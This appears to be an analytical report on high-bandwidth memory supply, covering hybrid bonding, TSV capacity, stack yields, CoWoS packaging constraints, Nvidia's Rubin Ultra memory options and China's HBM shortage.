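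Misalignment is probably less of a problem for HBM. Chen and Gupta recommend keeping it within half the diameter of the lower pad, or 2.5 µm for the 5 µm pads in the Singapore stack. In *Technical Challenges for Ultra Fine Pitch Hybrid Bonding*, Woychik, Abdilla and colleagues (2026) describe a machine specified to place dies within 0.2 µm. Some of them work for Besi, which makes the machine, but even a much less accurate one would be sufficient for these pads.

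Thin dies are harder to bond. A team in Singapore found that dies with more than 150 µm of warpage wouldn't bond, and at a little over 120 µm their corners began peeling off within hours. Bonding succeeded only below 70 µm. Removing the temporary carrier also roughened the wafer's front so badly that the dies wouldn't bond until the team polished it again. The finished stack conducted current through all four dies, but the team was still trying to raise its electrical yield.

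Bonding whole wafers together would avoid handling individual dies but would join good dies to bad ones. If 80% of the dies on each wafer worked, only about 7% of 12-high stacks would contain only working dies. According to Semiconductor Engineering, companies are exploring a compromise in which they hybrid-bond dies in pairs and stack the pairs with microbumps.

### From HBM4 to HBM5

Samsung had hybrid-bonded samples well before HBM4 went into production. The slides for Kim's 2024 Samsung talk, *Advanced Packaging in the Era of HPC and AI*, list a functional 12-high sample from 2023 and a 16-high "D/C" sample, probably a daisy chain that tests the connections but stores no data. They also list hybrid bonding for 16-high HBM4 as in development. Tom's Hardware reports that Samsung publicly committed to the method for HBM4 in May 2025.

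HBM4 nevertheless kept its bumps. The reason usually given is that JEDEC's relaxed height limit let sixteen layers fit without hybrid bonding. Cost and yield must have mattered too, because JEDEC published the HBM4 standard a month before Samsung's reported commitment, so the limit can't be the whole explanation. A hybrid-bonded stack would have had to compete on price with stacks from established production lines.

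SK hynix has since built and validated its own 12-high hybrid-bonded stack. Kim Jong-hoon, a technical leader at the company, announced the result at a conference in Seoul, according to a report in the Korean trade publication The Elec cited in Zafar's *SK hynix Verifies 12-Die Hybrid Bonded HBM Stack*. Kim wouldn't disclose the yield but said the company was still working to raise it to a level suitable for mass production.

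On 23 August 2026, Jaesik Lee told the Hot Chips conference that SK hynix didn't expect hybrid bonding to be ready for HBM4E, which leaves HBM5 as the earliest possibility. In September, Kim Ji-hoon, a senior director at SK hynix's American arm, said that adopting it would require a yield of 90 to 98% and a lifetime of three to five years, according to Herald Economy's *HBM 수율·수명 충족해야 하이브리드 본딩 도입* (2026). If Kim meant the yield of finished stacks, even the lower figure would require about 99.5% of bonds to succeed in a 20-high stack, and would exceed the HBM4 yields reported in the press for existing methods.

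Samsung also appears to be starting slowly, according to reports based on unnamed sources. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Builds Hybrid Bonding Mass Production Line* (2026) cites The Elec's report that Samsung plans a line with about 50 hybrid bonders for both HBM and logic chips. Deliveries would begin near the end of 2026, but Samsung reportedly expects large-scale production only around 2030, or 2029 according to Weekly Post. The Elec reports that Besi's machine costs about 6 billion won ($4.3 million), twice as much as competing machines. SK hynix reportedly placed its first order for mass-production equipment in March 2026, for a single system worth about 20 billion won.

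The height limit may rise again. Tom's Hardware reports industry discussions of 825 to 900 µm for 20-high stacks, and TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Reportedly Reconsider Hybrid Bonding Timeline* (2026) cites a ZDNet report that JEDEC is discussing 900 to 1,000 µm. At 900 µm, the 20-high stack in the earlier example would have 190 µm left for its top and base dies even with 7 µm gaps, nearly as much as hybrid bonding leaves at 775 µm. But the stack would stand 125 µm above a standard processor, so packaging companies would have to raise the processor or change how they attach the cooling.

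New cooling structures also weaken the case for hybrid bonding. SK hynix's iHBM puts blocks of silicon that conduct heat but not electricity over the part of the base die that communicates with the processor, where heat is most concentrated. SK hynix says this lowers thermal resistance by more than 30% and works with its existing MR-MUF process (The Korea Times, 2026). Samsung is developing a similar structure called Heat Path Block, and TrendForce reports that both are being tested for HBM5. SK hynix can't add its blocks to generations already in design, according to Jaesik Lee, so they won't help HBM4E.

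Demand for taller stacks is also weak. An unnamed memory executive cited by ZDNet described talks with customers about 16-high HBM as limited and expected 12-high to remain the main form of HBM4E. Hybrid bonding could still become necessary if future HBM needs far more connections in the same area. Semiconductor Engineering expects HBM5 to double the data lines to 4,096, but that wouldn't by itself force makers to give up solder. Microbumps have traditionally been about 40 µm apart, and Kumar and colleagues put their practical limit at 20 µm. Halving the spacing would fit four times as many bumps in the same area.

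## Has TSV capacity limited the output of AI accelerators?

A memory maker's TSV capacity is the number of DRAM wafers it can put through its TSV process each month. The supply of dies depends on this capacity, and yield determines how many good stacks the maker gets from those dies. TSV capacity is the usual measure of how much HBM a company can make, and a shortage could limit the world's output of AI accelerators.

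### What the measure counts

To make HBM, an ordinary DRAM factory has to add tools to etch, fill and expose the vias, as well as more bumping equipment. Patel and colleagues call the TSV tools the main bottleneck in converting ordinary DRAM capacity to HBM, which they say is why the industry quotes HBM capacity in TSV wafers.

TSV capacity is an incomplete measure of HBM supply, because a maker also needs DRAM wafers for the TSV line, machines to stack and test the dies, and a customer that has approved the product.

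A wafer also holds fewer bits when it is made into HBM instead of standard DRAM. The density of SK hynix's memory falls from 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre in DDR4 to 0.16 in HBM3, a 46% drop that doesn't include any difference in yield. The gap with DDR5 is smaller. Wu (2024), in *2024 HBM Supply Bit Growth Estimated to Reach 260%*, estimates that an HBM die is 35 to 45% larger than a DDR5 die of the same capacity and process, and that its yield is 20 to 30% lower. If the yield difference is relative and not in percentage points, each good gigabyte of HBM uses the wafer area that would produce about 1.7 to 2.1 good gigabytes of DDR5.

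### From wafers to accelerators

A simple formula links wafers to output:

finished stacks = wafers × good dies per wafer × stack yield ÷ dies per stack

Suppose a maker has 1,200 good 24-gigabit DRAM dies and each bond succeeds 99% of the time. An 8-high stack of these dies holds 24 GB, and a 12-high stack holds 36 GB.

| | 8-high | 12-high |
|---|---|---|
| Stacks started | 150 | 100 |
| Good stacks | 138 | 89 |
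| Accelerators with eight stacks each | 17 | 11 |
| Memory per accelerator | 192 GB | 288 GB |

The shorter stacks supply about 56% more accelerators, but each accelerator loses 96 GB, a third of its memory. The shorter stacks also waste fewer dies, which raises total memory by only about 4%.

If TSV capacity were the only limit, the gain would be larger, with 8-high stacks allowing about 64% more accelerators than 12-high stacks. The top die needs no vias, so an 8-high stack uses seven DRAM dies from the TSV line and a 12-high stack uses eleven.

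Samsung was putting about 75,000 wafers a month into HBM4 in September 2026, according to industry sources cited in TrendForce's *Micron Reportedly to Add 60K HBM Wafers/M, Reaching 100K by Year-End* (2026). About 450 dies with the footprint of SK hynix's HBM4 fit on a wafer. If 80% of the dies and 80% of the 12-high stacks passed, those wafers would supply about 225,000 accelerators a month with eight stacks each. At a stack yield of 60%, they would supply about 169,000. By this rough estimate, raising stack yield from 60% to 80% would increase output by a third without any new TSV tools.

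### The estimates since 2024

HBM brought in about 8.4% of DRAM revenue in 2023. In March 2024, Wu expected the industry to devote about 250,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of the year, or 14% of DRAM capacity. The table gives estimates by maker, in thousands of wafers a month.

| Date of estimate | Period it covers | SK hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | End of 2024 (forecast) | 120–125 | 130 | 20 |
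| September 2024 | End of 2025 (forecast) | 25% growth in a year | 170 | – |
| 2024 | End of 2025 (forecast) | – | – | 60 |
| October 2025 | 2025 | 150 | – | – |
| September 2026 | 2025 | – | – | 40–50 |
| September 2026 | 2026 | 150–200 | 150–200 | about 100 by year-end |

The March 2024 figures come from Wu and from Asia Business Daily's *Lack of Essential TSV Process Experience for 5th Gen HBM Production*, and the September 2024 forecasts come from TrendForce (2024). TrendForce also relayed the forecast for Micron from Taiwan's Commercial Times. The October 2025 figure is from TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2025). The 2026 estimates come from the Korean trade paper ETNews and are for "HBM capacity", which stacking or testing could limit as easily as making the vias.

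The forecast for SK hynix was about right, since 25% growth from 120,000 gives the 150,000 that TrendForce later reported. Other forecasts were too high. Commercial Times expected 540,000 HBM wafers a month worldwide by the end of 2025, but the 2026 estimates for the three big makers add up to 400,000 to 500,000, including Micron's target for the end of 2026. Samsung was processing about 150,000 wafers a month for HBM in September 2026, while TrendForce had forecast nine months earlier that its capacity would be 170,000. Samsung may have installed less capacity than it planned or left some tools idle.

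Micron is expanding fastest. It plans to add capacity for up to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 at its plants in Taiwan and Singapore, according to *美 마이크론, HBM 생산능력 2배 확대…삼성·SK 격차 줄인다* (권, 2026). The 12-high HBM4 that Nvidia buys made up 20 to 30% of Micron's HBM early in the year and could reach half by year-end.

SK hynix's latest investment is in the steps that follow TSV formation. The company is discussing orders for equipment to bond, cut and inspect HBM4, probably for its P&T6 plant in Cheongju, according to equipment suppliers cited in *“AI 불확실 우려에도 수요 견고”…SK하이닉스, HBM4 생산능력 더 키운다* (권, 2026). The plant could add more than 20,000 wafers a month at full operation, and SK hynix wants the machines installed in the first half of 2027. If SK hynix were short mainly of TSV tools, it would be unlikely to start with bonders and saws. It may be buying TSV tools separately, but the reported orders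 suggest that stacking and testing also limit its output.

### 2023 and 2024: packaging was probably tighter

An accelerator needs both HBM and the packaging that joins it to the processor, so the scarcer of the two limits output. Most leading accelerators use CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), a packaging process from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains the research group's supply estimates, puts CoWoS capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 35,000 to 40,000 a year later. (These are packaging wafers, so the numbers aren't comparable with TSV wafers.)

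Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the major bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output, while much of the HBM went to other buyers. In December 2024 alone, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers.

Seven million stacks would be enough for 875,000 eight-stack accelerators. But the stacks sold for about $200 each, so they were probably older generations of HBM that Nvidia's newest processors couldn't use. The shipments therefore show that Samsung had TSV capacity to make HBM for other buyers, but not that Nvidia could have bought more of the HBM it wanted.

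Samsung's position in 2024 is stronger evidence against TSV capacity as the main limit. Wu expected Samsung to end the year with slightly more capacity than SK hynix, yet SK hynix held over 90% of the market for HBM3, the mainstream product at the time. By September, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron had all submitted 12-high HBM3E for validation, the customer's test of whether a part is good enough to buy, and TrendForce found Samsung progressing more slowly than the other two.

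Micron is the best example of a TSV limit in this period. Asia Business Daily reported that Micron's capacity for 2024 would be about half of what the industry had expected, mainly because the company had little experience with TSVs. That shortfall, perhaps 20,000 wafers a month, was about 8% of the capacity Wu forecast for the industry.

There is less evidence for 2023 because Epoch AI's quarterly estimates start in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes advanced logic, CoWoS and HBM as all in tight supply since 2023, without singling out any of them. In November 2024, The Next Platform's *We Can’t Get Enough HBM, Or Stack It Up High Enough* attributed the shortage of accelerators to both HBM and interposer packaging.

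### 2025 and early 2026: HBM became tighter

CoWoS capacity nearly doubled in 2025, and Epoch AI concludes that memory became the bottleneck that year. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates that the same four designers used over 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers.

Those shares are weaker evidence of a shortage than they seem, because HBM and CoWoS have few uses outside AI, and the biggest AI chip designers would buy most of the supply even if there were too much of it. The designers' share of HBM also jumped in the first quarter of 2025, just after US export controls shut out Chinese buyers. Epoch AI's estimate of the whole HBM market fell that quarter from $7.5 billion to $6.5 billion. Better evidence of a shortage is that all three makers had effectively sold out, and that customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at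 SK hynix.

HBM can also be in short supply for reasons other than TSV capacity. In October 2025, TrendForce named yield and certification as the limits on near-term supply and called expansion of the back end critical. Nvidia had also raised its requirements for HBM4, so the makers had to submit new samples. In February, TrendForce's *HBM4 Validation Expected in 2Q26* (2026) reported that all three makers were still in the final stages of validation. 권 reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on 5 June that all three had passed and were in mass production. Until the makers passed, more TSV capacity could have done little to speed up deliveries of approved HBM4.

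Pressure on HBM supply also varied. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* for the first quarter of 2026 reported that supply and demand were converging because delays to new AI chips had left customers with unused stock. This is hard to reconcile with a constant shortage, although makers can sell out a year's production under contract while some buyers hold inventory.

The shortage of packaging capacity continued to ease in 2026. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, a newsletter citing TrendForce, projects that the CoWoS shortfall will shrink from about 20% early in the year to about 10% by the end, and argues that the allocation of HBM is now the main constraint.

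### Rubin Ultra and the shortage of DRAM wafers

Nvidia had planned to use 12-high HBM4E in Rubin Ultra, a processor due in the second half of 2027. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) reports that early in the third quarter of 2026 Nvidia began to consider 8-high HBM4E and both 12-high and 8-high HBM4. Three people with direct knowledge told The Information that Nvidia was testing at least three versions, partly because it might not be able to get enough memory for the original design.

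Some samples have 192 GB or 256 GB of HBM, according to the Korean news site iNews24. Nvidia first announced up to 1 TB, and the current Rubin has 288 GB. These two sample capacities match eight 8-high stacks of 24-gigabit and 32-gigabit dies, respectively, so Nvidia seems to be testing the trade-off in the worked example above.

TrendForce gives two causes for the review. A general DRAM shortage in 2027 will limit the wafers that makers can give to HBM, and nobody knows when 12-high HBM4E will pass validation or how quickly its yield will rise. Neither cause is a shortage of TSV tools, though faulty vias could account for some of the yield problem, as could bonding, heat or the DRAM itself. On TrendForce's account, TSV capacity therefore explains little of the review. Nvidia's response doesn't show whether TSV capacity is short, because shorter stacks would help with a shortage of DRAM wafers,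 TSV tools or bonders.

Wafers are scarce partly because ordinary DRAM has become so profitable. In January 2026, S&P Global (2026) reported forecasts that makers' prices for ordinary DRAM would rise by 54 to 116% that year, and their HBM prices by much less. TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Reported 15% Server Hike Boosts Samsung, SK hynix* (2026) cites an estimate that HBM's profitability trails DDR5's by about 40 percentage points. In the first quarter, 64 GB server modules overtook HBM in both revenue and profit per wafer. HBM fell behind because makers usually sell it on annual contracts, so its price adjusts slowly.

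A maker in this position might leave TSV tools idle and sell the wafers as DDR5. That would be consistent with Samsung's 150,000 wafers a month, though no report confirms that Samsung is doing this. The incentive to sell DDR5 instead of HBM may weaken in 2027, since analysts expect HBM contract prices to rise by more than 50%.

Micron's expansion is the best argument that TSV capacity has limited output, because a company with plenty of TSV capacity would have no reason to double its HBM lines. Every wafer moved to HBM has to go through a TSV line, so TSV capacity has to grow with demand. But Micron expects to double its capacity in about a year, and a new DRAM factory usually takes longer than that, so a shortage of TSV tools looks easier to fix than a shortage of DRAM factory capacity.

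Samsung and SK hynix plan to ship 8-high HBM4 to Nvidia in volume from the second quarter of 2027, according to 장 (2026), *삼성·SK, 내년 2월 HBM4 8단 양산 출하...엔비디아향 공급*. (The headline gives February, but the article and an English report by DIGITIMES both give the second quarter.) 장 attributes the shift to 8-high stacks to heat and stability of supply, while Wang (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*, emphasises cost. As of August, Nvidia hadn't settled the final design.

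Forecasts make some reduction in memory per chip likely. TrendForce expects shipments of HBM, measured in bits, to grow by 50 to 60% in 2027. Huang expects Nvidia's chip sales to double (이, 2026, *젠슨 황 "엔비디아, 내년 칩 판매 2배" 전망에…삼전·닉스, '차세대 HBM 전환' 빨라지나*). If both are right and Nvidia's share of HBM stays the same, its average chip will have 20 to 25% less memory. Cutting every stack from twelve dies to eight would reduce memory per chip by a third.

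### China

Chinese accelerator makers face a more severe shortage. The United States tightened its controls on HBM in December 2024. Patel and colleagues explain that the rules ban exports of separate stacks to China but allow processors with HBM already attached if their computing power is below a limit. Some buyers got around the ban by removing the memory from these processors. HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price, according to *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026), which relays a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources.

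Controls on equipment make it harder for China to build its own supply. XMC and SJSemi, which make and package HBM for Huawei, are on a US trade blacklist that restricts their purchases of tools with American content. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, built a large stockpile of tools before the controls tightened. In August 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT's TSV capacity would match Micron's by the end of that year. By the later ETNews estimate, that would have been about 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month.

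Whatever capacity CXMT had installed, no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume in late November 2026, according to Downing (2026) in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*. Huawei was shipping accelerators with HBM but hadn't named the memory's manufacturer.

CXMT has sent HBM3E samples to several Chinese chip designers, and in late October it expected to begin limited production within two months. Only 20 to 30% of its output was usable, compared with about 70% at SK hynix. If the two yields measure the same thing, CXMT needs 2.3 to 3.5 times as many dies for each good stack. At a 25% yield, 45,000 wafers a month would produce as much usable memory as 16,000 wafers at SK hynix's yield, assuming the same dies per wafer and stack height. One of Reuters' sources said the samples performed more like SK hynix's older HBM3 than its HBM3E.

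CXMT has plenty of experience with ordinary memory and earned 10% of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026. But it has difficulty turning DRAM into working HBM, and its installed TSV capacity is a poor guide to how soon it will succeed. Meanwhile, Chinese chip designers can't get enough advanced memory to raise production. In September, Huawei, Cambricon and two other companies raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50% as memory costs rose.
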